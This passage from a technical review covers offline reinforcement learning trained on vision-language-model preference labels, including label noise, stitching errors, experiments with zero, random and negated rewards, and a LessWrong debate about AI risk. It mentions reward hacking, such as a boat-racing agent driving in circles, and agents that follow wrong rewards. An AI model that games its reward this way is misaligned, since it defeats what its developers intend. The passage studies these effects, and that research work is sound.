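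The remaining labels train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. Each "clip" here is a single image, so the reward scores how the scene looks at one moment. The reward model scores every step in the log, including the many that the vision-language model never compared. Implicit Q-learning then trains a policy on the scored log.

Wang and colleagues state that their main assumption is that success must be visible in the images. The labels need not show how to achieve it. If the reward model scores an open drawer above a closed one, the value function can learn which arm movements open the drawer.

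### Whether the labels mattered

Venkataraman and colleagues used four simulated tasks: opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and straightening a rope. Each task had three logs, one each from random actions ("random"), a partly trained policy ("medium") and a fully trained policy ("expert").

A policy can achieve a high success rate by repeating good behaviour from the log, even if the labels are poor. One baseline therefore used the same algorithm but gave every step the dataset's average true reward, so the reward contained no information about which behaviour was better. The table gives success rates for the first two tasks and returns for Cartpole, where values closer to zero are better.

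| Task | Log | True reward | Machine labels | Constant reward | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Drawer | Random | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| | Medium | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| | Expert | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Soccer | Random | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| | Medium | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| | Expert | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Cartpole | Random | −94 | −213 | −2,538 | −1,817 |
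| | Medium | −99 | −145 | −237 | −165 |
| | Expert | −84 | −79 | −81 | −79 |

On random data, the labels made a large difference, closing 90% of the gap between training with constant rewards and training with true rewards on Open Drawer, and 95% on Cartpole. The labels also seemed to help on Soccer, but results there varied by about 0.1 across only three runs, so the evidence is weak. On expert data, the labels made no visible difference on any task, since copying the logged actions was already enough. On medium data, Cartpole was the only task where they clearly helped.

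The random-data result may depend partly on where the labels came from. For the simulated tasks, Venkataraman and colleagues reused labels that Gemini 1.0 Pro had produced for the earlier online project. The labelled image pairs came from a robot that was learning the task, so they probably included more partial and complete successes than a log of random actions would. A reward model trained only on labels from the random log might have been worse.

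### Deliberately wrong labels

Venkataraman and colleagues also replaced the machine labels with labels from the true reward and then flipped some of them. Flipping a quarter of them leaves the right order learnable, flipping half turns the labels into coin tosses, and flipping three quarters reverses the order. In a further version, a label was more likely to be wrong the more alike the two states were, because Wang and colleagues had found that vision-language models err in this way. These are the success rates on Open Drawer:

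| Log | 25% wrong | 50% wrong | 75% wrong | Wrong mostly for similar states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Expert | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The policy trained on the expert log still opened the drawer 92% of the time when most labels favoured the wrong image. Success on expert data is therefore almost no evidence of a labeller's accuracy.

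Venkataraman and colleagues conclude that the system tolerates 25% errors. That holds for the random and expert logs, but on the medium log success fell from 0.95 to 0.52. On the random log, success was 0.91 with machine labels, 0.51 with coin-toss labels and 0.19 with a constant reward. An arbitrary reward can evidently produce useful behaviour by luck, which makes the constant-reward baseline too easy to beat.

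Errors concentrated on similar states were disastrous on Open Drawer but fairly mild on Cartpole, where the policy learned from the random log scored −215, compared with −2,678 for coin tosses. How much damage such errors do depends on whether the task requires fine distinctions.

### Dressing an arm

In the real-world test, a Sawyer robot arm pulled one sleeve of a garment towards the shoulder. The log came from an earlier study in which a robot dressed people. It contains 485 attempts (26,158 steps), some of which failed because the policy that produced them was trained in simulation and did not transfer perfectly. GPT-4o compared 4,000 random pairs of images. A simple set of coordinates can't describe the shape of cloth, so the reward model and the policy took point clouds as input, which are sets of three-dimensional points from a depth camera.

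Venkataraman and colleagues tested the policy on a manikin and on a second robot arm, a ViperX 300 S, in a pose like a person stretching a forearm outwards. Neither was in the training data. They tried three garments, five times each, on both arms. A trial ended after 60 steps or when the force on the gripper exceeded 7 newtons, and the score was the fraction of the arm the sleeve covered. They compared the policy with DP3, a strong behavioural cloning method that also uses point clouds.

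Offline RL-VLM-F and DP3 both covered about 90% of the manikin's arm. On the robot arm, Offline RL-VLM-F covered 83% on average and DP3 covered 32%. DP3 kept pushing forwards instead of following the forearm, and the garment often got stuck.

Venkataraman and colleagues attribute the gap to their method optimizing "the true task objective" instead of imitating failures. More exactly, it optimizes a reward inferred from GPT-4o's labels. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the labels, because the experiment had no constant-reward baseline and the two systems differ in their learning algorithms as well as in their use of labels. The reward also leaves out force, since an image shows how far a sleeve has moved but not how hard it is pulling. The limit of 7 newtons was a stopping rule in the test, separate from the learned reward.

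From some camera angles, GPT-4o did not detect that the robot was holding the garment and treated the person as already dressed. It also missed small signs of progress early in an attempt and once reported a hanger that was not there. Its labels were noisy when two images were nearly identical, so the system compared only frames separated by a minimum number of steps. This rule reduces noise but does not correct the camera-angle mistake, which probably recurs whenever the same view does and is therefore a label bias. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that a fixed camera can lose so much information that no model could reproduce the true labels from its images.

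### How accurate machine labels are

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports how often its labels agreed with the true reward, which Venkataraman and colleagues did not report. Luu's team asked Gemini to compare 10,000 pairs of clips for each of four simulated tasks, showing it the first, middle and last frame of each clip. Between 69% and 81% of the labels were correct.

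Their method, PLARE, trains the policy on these labels directly. Luu and colleagues wanted to avoid a chain in which errors in the reward model spread to the value estimates and then to the policy. PLARE uses contrastive preference learning, which gives each clip $\sigma$ a score based on how probable the policy finds its actions:

$$S(\sigma)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t),\qquad P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{e^{S(\sigma_1)}}{e^{S(\sigma_1)}+e^{\lambda S(\sigma_2)}}.$$

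Here $\alpha$ scales the scores and $\lambda$ reduces the weight of the rejected clip. Training raises the probability of the actions in preferred clips relative to those in rejected ones. With $\lambda$ below 1, the loss also falls if the policy makes the actions in both clips more probable by the same factor. This keeps the policy close to logged behaviour, so the method has a conservative element even though it learns no value function.

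The table compares success rates. Offline RL-VLM-F used the same machine labels as PLARE. The last column shows contrastive preference learning with labels from the true reward.

| Task | Correct labels | Behavioural cloning | Offline RL-VLM-F | PLARE | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 70% | 61.5 | 67.4 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Sweep Into | 69% | 49.3 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| Plate Slide | 81% | 39.1 | 49.0 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
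| Door Open | 70% | 57.5 | 65.2 | 70.9 | 85.0 |

PLARE averaged 70.0, compared with 61.7 for Offline RL-VLM-F. Part of this lead may come from tuning. Luu and colleagues chose PLARE's dropout rate (the share of the network switched off at random during training) for each task based on success rate, and they suggest that Offline RL-VLM-F's reward model needed more tuning than it got.

Label errors reduced performance by 2 points on Drawer Open, 18 on Sweep Into and 14 on Door Open, even though label accuracy was almost the same on all three tasks. Accuracy gives every mistake equal weight, but mislabelling a comparison between two useless movements matters less than getting wrong whether the cube went into the hole.

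Ties cause a similar difficulty. Gemini labelled 3% of pairs on Drawer Open and 36% on Plate Slide as ties. Dropping them improved all four policies, and the Plate Slide score rose from 51.1 to 56.3. But the reward or policy is then learned from the easier comparisons. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision-language models still often abstain when a comparison is visually hard. Its system selects pairs that the model can probably tell apart, and it reached 88.9% average success, 23.3 points above the baselines. However, it trains online, so it can look for better pairs in new behaviour, which a fixed log does not allow.

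### When machine labels beat the script

In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a labeller specifically for robot tasks. They recorded expert, half-finished and random attempts at 45 simulated tasks, so they could rank the attempts at each task by how each was produced. The labeller also learned to rate a video that matched the written instruction higher than one of another task, and to rate two videos equally when neither matched.

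On five unseen tasks, 97.4% of its labels matched those of a script that used the true reward. This is much higher than Gemini's accuracy in PLARE, but the comparisons were probably easier, because Liu and colleagues first sorted the trajectories into two clusters and drew clips from each, whereas PLARE used random pairs.

They then trained three kinds of offline algorithm on 100 labels per task. The first fits a reward model to the preferences, then runs implicit Q-learning. The second, inverse preference learning, fits the $Q$ function to the preferences, and the third, contrastive preference learning, fits the policy to them.

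| Algorithm | Scripted labels | VLP labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model and implicit Q-learning | 62.9 | 71.0 |
| Inverse preference learning | 55.2 | 57.5 |
| Contrastive preference learning | 78.0 | 83.8 |

The machine labels did better on average with all three. The largest difference was on Button Press, where success with implicit Q-learning rose from 72.6% to 90.1%, although the two sets of labels disagreed on only about seven pairs in a hundred. Liu and colleagues suspect that the simulator's reward describes this task badly and that the labeller came closer to the written goal. That is possible, but a difference that depends on seven labels may not appear with a different sample of pairs.

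On another task, Faucet Close, more accurate labels did not produce a better policy. VLP's labels agreed with the script every time, and the policy trained on them had a 51.1% success rate. Labels from CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a text, agreed only 38% of the time, but the resulting policy had a 60.2% success rate. The labels mattered more on Window Open, where VLP's were 98% accurate and led to 69.7% success, while another model's were 16% accurate and led to 22.2%. A policy's success rate is therefore a poor measure of its labeller's accuracy unless success on the task has first been shown to depend on the labels.

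Labellers are also becoming more general. *Robometer* (2026) describes a reward model trained on a million trajectories, including failures, from 21 kinds of robot. It can score logs for offline training. One such model could replace the separate labellers now used for each task, but its mistakes would affect every policy trained on its scores.

### How reward errors add up across joined trajectories

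Stitching lets an offline algorithm combine the best parts of different trajectories. When a reward model supplies the rewards, the algorithm also tends to select the parts that the model overrates. For example, imagine a task with ten stages, where the log contains two equally good ways to proceed at each stage. The reward model scores each option 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low, at random. The higher-scoring option is overrated three times in four, so choosing it adds an average error of 0.25 per stage, or 2.5 over the task. If the algorithm instead chose between two complete trajectories, it would overestimate the higher-scoring one by only about 0.9, because many errors cancel within a trajectory.

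*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a six-state example. A robot starts in state 1 or 2, passes through 3 or 4, and ends in 5 or 6. The reward model gives the step from 4 to 5 a reward of 3, but the true reward is 2.

| Route | In the log | True return | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
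| 1 → 3 → 5 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 → 4 → 6 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 2 → 4 → 5 | Yes | 3 | 4 |
| 2 → 4 → 6 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 → 4 → 5 | No | 2 | 3 |

The reward model ranks all the logged routes correctly, so comparisons between them would not reveal the error. But from state 1 it scores the stitched route above the best logged one. Implicit Q-learning with an expectile of 0.9 values state 4 at about 2.45, so it favours going there over state 3. With the true reward, it would value state 4 at 1.64 and favour state 3.

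In-sample learning gives no protection here, because every action on the stitched route is in the log. Only the combination is new.

Tu and colleagues respond by making the policy rely more on whole trajectories. They use a Decision Transformer, a sequence model that learns to predict logged actions from past states and actions and from the return still to come. When asked for a high return, it tends to repeat what high-return trajectories did. From state 1 it would choose state 3, because the best logged trajectory from there did. The policy minimizes

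$$\mathcal{L}_\pi=\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\hat a)\big],$$

where $\hat a$ is the action the policy proposes. The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and grows during training, so the policy first learns to follow good trajectories and only later to improve on them by stitching. The method also trains several reward models, puts their outputs on a common scale and averages them.

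Combining imitation with value learning gave an average score of 82.9 on nine simulated walking and running datasets, compared with 73.3 for implicit Q-learning and 67.5 for a Decision Transformer alone. Holding $\lambda$ constant reduced the score to 79.6. Crowdworkers provided the preference labels in these tests. The same kind of stitching error can occur with machine labels, but the experiments do not measure how often.

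The Decision Transformer computes the "return still to come" from the learned reward, so it also reproduces any bias in how the labels rank complete trajectories. If a labeller consistently preferred route 1 → 4 → 6 to the better route 1 → 3 → 5, the method would imitate the worse route.

### A reward model that labels its own data

Another way to reduce errors is to collect more comparisons, which a reward model can label. In *LEASE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) first train three reward models on 100 labelled pairs. They also train a model of how the robot's actions change its state, and use it to simulate new trajectories under the current policy. The reward models then label pairs of these trajectories. A filter keeps a pair only if the average probability of the winning label exceeds a threshold (0.85 for walking and running, 0.95 for a robotic hand) and the standard deviation across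 the three models is below 0.05 or 0.08, depending on the offline algorithm. Training then continues on the original and new labels together.

LEASE uses no new real behaviour and no outside labels, but it generates simulated behaviour, so its training is not strictly offline. The policy still learns from the original log.

The filter raised the accuracy of the generated labels from 85.4% to 87.4% on three robotic-hand tasks. That is a small gain, but Liu and colleagues also found that training on unfiltered labels made the reward model worse than training on the original 100 alone. The effect on policies varied with the algorithm:

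| Tasks and algorithm | 100 labels | LEASE, from 100 labels | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, conservative Q-learning | 59.4 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| Walking and running, implicit Q-learning | 65.2 | 66.4 | 77.9 |
| Robotic hand, conservative Q-learning | 59.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| Robotic hand, implicit Q-learning | 67.1 | 71.3 | 70.1 |

In the first row, LEASE almost matched the result obtained with twenty times as many labels, though most of its gain came from one dataset whose results varied widely. In the second row, it recovered only about a tenth of the difference.

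A confidence filter tests whether the reward models agree, but models trained on the same labels can agree on the same mistake. Suppose GPT-4o's camera-angle error had entered the original labels of a dressing task, so that all three reward models had learned to treat one view of a bare arm as a dressed arm. For a new pair with that view, they might assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 to the wrong image. The pair would pass both tests, with an average of 0.96 and a standard deviation of about 0.01. A correct label for a subtle difference, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, would be rejected because its average is too low. The filter would add more copies of the bias and remove some of the evidence against it. A weaker bias might not reach the confidence threshold, but reward models learn a strong and regular one with confidence.

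Liu and colleagues' error bound for the reward model contains a term proportional to the share of generated labels that are wrong, and generating more pairs does not shrink that term. The bound also treats the original labels as correct, so it would not reflect any bias in them.

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that self-labelling made a hopping robot perform worse. Implicit Q-learning scored 36.5 with ten original labels, but the score fell to 9.3 when an earlier method, SURF, used the reward model to label more pairs. They attribute the drop to confirmation bias, in which the reward model trains on its own early mistakes.

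Their alternative takes the extra labels from a separate video model trained on recordings of everyday human activity. The method matches each unlabelled clip to the most similar labelled clips and carries over their preferences. It scored 91.1 on the same hopping task. Across four tasks from Meta-World, a standard set of simulated robot-arm problems, it averaged 67.6, compared with 31.0 for the ten labels alone and 80.1 when a script labelled all the extra pairs. The reward model no longer trains on its own guesses, but Luu and colleagues caution that biases in the video model can pass into the reward and then into the policy.

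## Offline agents trained on deliberately wrong rewards

A robot trained on an expert log still opened its drawer 92% of the time when three quarters of its labels were wrong. This suggests that offline algorithms may often succeed for reasons that have little to do with the reward. One way to test this is to replace a benchmark's rewards with useless or reversed ones and retrain the same algorithms.

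### Zero and constant rewards

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained policies on 17 D4RL datasets using the true rewards, the dataset's average reward at every step, or zeros. They were developing a way to learn rewards from comparisons, and a benchmark can't be used to judge a learned reward if policies score well without it.

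The published scores come from advantage-weighted regression, the weighted copying used as the last step of implicit Q-learning. Here it runs on its own and estimates values from the returns in the log. Hopper is a one-legged robot and halfcheetah is a two-legged runner. Each task has its own units, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
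|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Halfcheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Hopper, random | 123 | 130 | 29 | 18 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Merging traffic | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

On the medium logs, policies trained with every reward set to zero achieved 84% of the return obtained with the true rewards for hopper and 95% for halfcheetah. In the small maze, almost all of the advantage over a random policy disappeared, and in the medium maze and the traffic task, policies trained on uninformative rewards did worse than a random policy. The maze logs record a ball rolling between randomly chosen points, so a policy that copies them mostly wanders instead of going to the one fixed target the task requires.

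Shin and colleagues' halfcheetah scores are poor support for their conclusion that expert data make a reward unnecessary. With the true reward, the policy scored 468 when trained on the expert log and 4,096 when trained on the medium one, so the algorithm was evidently failing on the expert log whatever the reward.

If every reward is zero, every advantage is also zero, so every logged action gets the weight $e^0=1$. Advantage-weighted regression then becomes behavioural cloning, which explains the zero-reward results. Its score depends only on how well imitating the logged actions works.

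A constant reward also leads to cloning when all trajectories have the same length, at least in deterministic tasks. But when some end early, a positive constant makes the algorithm copy the longer ones more. A hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so longer episodes are usually better. On the random hopper log, the agent trained with the constant reward scored 130, and the one trained with zero reward scored 29. The constant-reward baseline in the drawer experiments is therefore a clean control only if trajectory length is unrelated to success.

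To test reward learning, Shin and colleagues kept five datasets on which uninformative rewards had done badly. In the two mazes, a script answered at most 15 comparisons. The first five were random, and the rest were chosen because several reward models disagreed about them. Policies trained on the resulting rewards got 93.5% and 86.4% of the way from random behaviour to the score achieved with true rewards, so labels clearly matter on datasets like these.

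### Three wrong rewards and five algorithms

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three kinds of wrong reward: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 for each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents in total.

Two of the five algorithms tested, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. Each trains a critic, the network that estimates values, to give the policy the lowest value consistent with the data. The other three are implicit Q-learning, conservative Q-learning and the Decision Transformer. The table gives D4RL scores for three of the five, averaged over ten runs. A "medium-replay" log mixes behaviour from many policies, and a "medium-expert" log combines a medium log with an expert one. Walker2d is a two-legged walking robot.

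| Log (average score in the log) | Algorithm | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium (44.3) | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| | Implicit Q-learning | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| | Conservative Q-learning | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay (15.0) | ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| | Implicit Q-learning | 61.0 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
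| | Conservative Q-learning | 79.7 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Walker2d, medium (62.0) | ATAC | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| | Implicit Q-learning | 78.4 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
| | Conservative Q-learning | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert (64.4) | ATAC | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| | Implicit Q-learning | 94.8 | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 |
| | Conservative Q-learning | 75.2 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |

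The most surprising result is in the first row, where ATAC trained an agent on the negated hopper reward. The true reward function rewards the robot for staying upright and moving forward, so an agent that maximized its negation without restraint should fall over at once. ATAC's agent instead stayed up for an average of 998 of a possible 1,000 steps and scored 91.5. The episodes in the log lasted 457 steps on average, and a cloned policy lasted 541.

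Hopper and walker2d episodes stop when the robot falls or reaches another bad state, so in most of these logs longer trajectories have higher returns. Li and colleagues call this a length bias. It is especially strong in the medium hopper log, where the score is almost proportional to length. The medium-replay logs contain many ways of staying upright, some much better than others, and in the hopper medium-replay log the wrong rewards lowered ATAC's score by 24 to 53 points.

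Every halfcheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs, so episode length does not indicate how well it runs. On most halfcheetah logs, agents trained on wrong rewards scored at best about as well as cloning would. The medium-expert log combines the medium log, which averages 40.7, with the expert log, which averages 88.1. Trained on it with negated rewards, the three algorithms in the table scored 41.0, 37.9 and 42.4, so they had apparently learned to imitate the slower half of the data. They stayed close to the logged behaviour, as conservative methods should, but favoured the part of it that the wrong reward rated higher, much as a restricted policy chose the overrated response B.

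The reward hardly mattered for most algorithms trained on expert logs. All five reached expert-level scores on walker2d and halfcheetah with every wrong reward. These results are much better evidence for the claim about expert data than the earlier halfcheetah scores. But on the expert hopper log, implicit Q-learning fell from 110.3 to between 48.5 and 73.5, and conservative Q-learning scored 0.7 with zero and random rewards.

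### Differences between the algorithms

When the rewards were wrong, conservative Q-learning failed almost completely on every walker2d log except the expert one. It scored about 108 on the expert log with every reward, but its best score on the other logs with wrong rewards was 28.0. The wrong rewards may not be the only cause, because Li and colleagues also deleted the final step of every fall from the hopper and walker2d logs with wrong rewards.

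Falls were deleted from the log because a policy could otherwise stay within the data by falling over. If the log includes a fall and marks it as the end of an episode, falling counts as behaviour that the data cover. Suppose the hopper's negated reward is −1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, hopping for ever is worth −100 and an immediate fall that ends the episode is worth −1, so a reward maximizer should fall. With the falls deleted, nothing in the log describes what happens after the robot tips over, so a pessimistic algorithm gives falling a very low value. The settings for ATAC and PSPI allowed value estimates as low as −200 for rewards of this size, which can make hopping for ever look like the better option.

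As a control, Li and colleagues trained on the true rewards with the falls deleted. ATAC scored 86.4 on the medium walker2d log, almost the same as before. Conservative Q-learning dropped from 81.4 to 2.1, about what it scored with zero rewards. Implicit Q-learning dropped from 78.4 to 39.3, lower than with any of the wrong rewards. So most of conservative Q-learning's collapse on walker2d probably comes from deleting the falls. Li and colleagues suggest that value learning becomes less stable without them.

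Changing the reward barely affected the Decision Transformer's performance. On the medium-expert halfcheetah log, its scores with the four rewards ranged from 78.3 to 81.1. This may be because it does not explicitly maximize a return.

Li and colleagues tuned each algorithm except the Decision Transformer separately for every combination of dataset and reward, choosing among up to four settings by the true score. Someone with only the wrong reward could not have done this, so the scores measure what the algorithms can achieve when they are trained on a wrong reward but tuned using the true score.

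The other main experiment covered 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, with 110 trajectories per task and new goal positions in the test. With wrong rewards, ATAC and PSPI generally did as well as cloning or better. On a peg-insertion task, cloning succeeded 58% of the time. With negated rewards, ATAC succeeded 92% of the time, implicit Q-learning 11%, and conservative Q-learning 0%. Conservative Q-learning succeeded only 8% of the time with the true rewards.

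Here too, the way an episode ended carried information. Li and colleagues changed the environment so that an episode ended with a special mark when the robot reached its goal, while failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. They note that the unmodified environment generally lacks any such helpful bias because all its trajectories have the same length. Since the mark appeared only on success, it was a kind of label, and it stayed correct in all these experiments however the rewards were changed.

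### A grid with a key and some lava

For example, an agent might move around a grid, earning +1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. The logged data is incomplete, and much of the behaviour in it is poor. Whoever collected the data stopped every trajectory that touched lava and let the others run to the end of the episode. An agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely.

Li and colleagues trained PEVI, a pessimistic algorithm, on this log. PEVI works backwards from the end of the episode like ordinary value learning, but it starts from a very low value for everything and subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is how many times the log contains that action in that state. The penalty for an action seen 100 times is a fifth of the penalty for an action seen 4 times.

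PEVI learned the same policy with each of the three wrong rewards, and that policy went to the key, whereas cloning failed. Even the negated reward, which gives the agent one point for touching lava, did not lead PEVI to the lava. A trajectory that touches lava stops early, so the log contains no later steps, and PEVI gives those missing steps the lowest possible value. That loss outweighs the point for the lava. Trajectories that reach the key never run out of data, because the agent can stay where it is.

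Behaviour cloning copies the actions in the log, including those that lead towards situations where the log ends. Pessimistic value learning carries the penalty for missing data back to earlier steps, so the agent turns away well before it reaches those situations. The paper's title calls this a "survival instinct". The phrase is a metaphor, because the agent only needs low value estimates for situations outside the data, not a representation of its own survival.

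### When staying within the data is enough

The general result treats pessimism as a constraint. Let $\tilde r$ be the wrong reward in the log, and let $c(s,a)$ be 1 if the data never contain action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi_c\le 0,$$

where $V^\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the policy's average return under the wrong reward and $V^\pi_c$ is its discounted count of steps outside the support. The constraint means that the policy should never leave the support, now or later. Subject to that, the policy still maximizes the wrong reward.

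The proof relies on the fact that many reward functions match the log on every recorded step and differ elsewhere. One of them imposes a huge penalty on every step outside the data's support. A pessimistic algorithm has to do nearly as well as any well-covered policy under all of these functions, including this one, so it cannot choose a policy that often leaves the support.

Whether the constraint helps depends on which policies satisfy it. Li and colleagues call a dataset positively biased if every policy that solves the constrained problem, for any wrong reward in a given class, also does well under the true reward $r$. They measure the bias as $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest shortfall

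$$V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi}\le\epsilon$$

of any such policy $\pi$ compared with the best policy $\pi^*$. (The full definition adds some slack for policies that solve the problem only approximately.) Data from an optimal policy have an infinite bias, because the only way to stay within the support is to behave optimally.

In the example with responses A, B and C, the log contains A, with a true reward of 1.0, and B, with a true reward of 0.2. If the class of wrong rewards includes one that ranks B first, the solution to the constrained problem is to answer B, with a shortfall of 0.8. The bias is then $1/0.8=1.25$, which is too small to help much. The problem also has only one step, so the policy cannot run out of data later, and nothing like the hopper's length bias can separate A from B.

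Li and colleagues describe offline learning as "doubly robust", meaning that it can find a near-optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data are positively biased, provided that the data cover an optimal policy and the algorithm is pessimistic enough. Their proofs cover ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, but not implicit Q-learning, conservative Q-learning or the Decision Transformer. The evidence for these three is only experimental, and it is mixed, as the table shows.

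The theorem also limits how often the policy enters states outside the data. If the log contains only safe states and some safe policy stays within it, the learned policy will probably stay safe too, whatever reward it is trained on. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated driving and navigation datasets by deleting every step with a recorded safety cost. ATAC then stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16, compared with 7 for the best specialized algorithm on each task. On the four circling tasks, its costs were about three to six times the limit. The filtering needs accurate safety labels, so supervision is still needed to choose the data, even if not to set the reward.

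### Measuring the bias, and data that point the wrong way

Li and colleagues recommend that benchmark studies train on wrong rewards as well as true ones, so that readers can tell how much of a score comes from the reward. They turn the result into an estimate of the positive bias:

$$\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\big(\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\big)}.$$

Here $\hat J^*$ is the estimated best possible return, and each $J$ is the true return of a policy trained on one of the wrong rewards. With $\hat J^*$ set to 100, ATAC's worst score of 91.5 on the medium hopper log gives a bias of about 12, and its worst score of 41.0 on the medium-expert halfcheetah log gives a bias of 1.7.

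Calculating this number requires the true return, so a team that relies on machine labels because it has no true reward can't use it to check whether its data would protect against a bad labeller. Zero, random and negated rewards are also only a few of the possible errors. A labeller that consistently favoured a fast but jerky motion would give a reward unlike any of the three, and data that protects against those three could still let an agent learn that motion.

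More varied data usually help offline learning when the reward is right, because they let the algorithm find better policies, but they can hurt when the reward is poor. When the log contains more kinds of behaviour, more policies satisfy the constraint, and training can select from among them one that scores well on the wrong reward. The drawer experiment fits this account, since flipped labels ruined the policy trained on the random log but barely affected the one trained on the expert log.

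Li and colleagues warn that the bias can also prevent the right reward from producing the right behaviour if the data are negatively related to what the user intends. In their example, a pessimistic algorithm may retain racial or gender bias from its data, and relabelling the same data with a different reward can't easily remove it.

Ordinary recording habits could cause the same problem in a robot log. Suppose engineers stop recording as soon as a robot finishes its task, without marking the end as a success, but let failed attempts run until a time limit. Successful trajectories would then be short, with no data after the task is finished, while failed attempts would be well covered for the full episode. A pessimistic algorithm's bias towards longer trajectories, which kept the hopper upright, would favour failure here.

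### The dispute over what this means for AI risk

These results came up in a debate about AI risk on the forum LessWrong in March 2024. The alignment researcher Alex Turner (2024) had argued in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that people misunderstand reinforcement learning when they describe it as creating systems that seek reward. He described the reward in modern methods as a tool that controls how strongly training updates the network.

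In the comments, a reader who broadly agreed with Turner argued that a different distinction matters, the one between online and offline learning. The commenter argued that online learning is unstable and is the main cause of well-known cases of reward hacking, such as an agent in a boat-racing game that drove in circles. Offline learning, in the commenter's view, is surprisingly robust to a misspecified reward, as the survival-instinct results show.

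A second commenter, arguing with the first about Turner's post, replied that the robustness comes from not attempting anything new. If the data contain no attempts at some behaviour, the agent can't learn what it would lead to and won't treat it as an opportunity. The commenter didn't find this very reassuring, because people build AI systems to gain new capabilities, and developers will use something else if this kind of training can't supply them.

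The respondent was partly sympathetic to this but pointed out that the hopper policies had learned to hop continuously from logs in which many attempts ended in a fall. The second commenter accepted that as slight generalization beyond the data but said that the future of AI would involve far more novelty.

The hopper scores support this limited answer. An agent that stays up for 998 steps after learning from episodes that averaged 457 has outperformed its data. It did so by joining movements that were each well covered in the data, so the whole trajectory was new but the single steps were not. The first commenter's general claim is harder to defend, because offline agents were robust on some logs and not on others. Even though the dataset was fixed, the halfcheetah agents trained on negated rewards followed the wrong reward to the slower half of their data.

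Offline learning can also go much further beyond its data than it did with the hopper. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random trajectories of a cart with a pole attached, each 200 steps long, and trained policies on comparisons that favoured different behaviours. In the data, the pole spun anticlockwise, with the cart in view, for an average of 72 steps per trajectory. A policy trained to prefer that direction did so for 190 steps. Another policy, trained on the same data to prefer clockwise spinning, managed 128 steps, compared with 71 in the data. The data covered both directions about equally, so the difference in direction came from the labels alone. A labeller that confused clockwise with anticlockwise would have produced a policy that spun the pole the wrong way, and staying within the data would not have prevented it.

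## Language models trained on comparisons labelled by another model

A chatbot's episode ends after one response, so its training has no equivalent of the length bias that kept the hopper upright. The labels mostly determine what it learns, as they did for the spinning pole. For chatbots, the labeller is often another language model.

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, was an influential early source of AI preference labels. It replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgements, while people still judged helpfulness. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) extended AI labelling to general conversation and released a dataset that developers of open models still use.

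### UltraFeedback, from prompts to pairs

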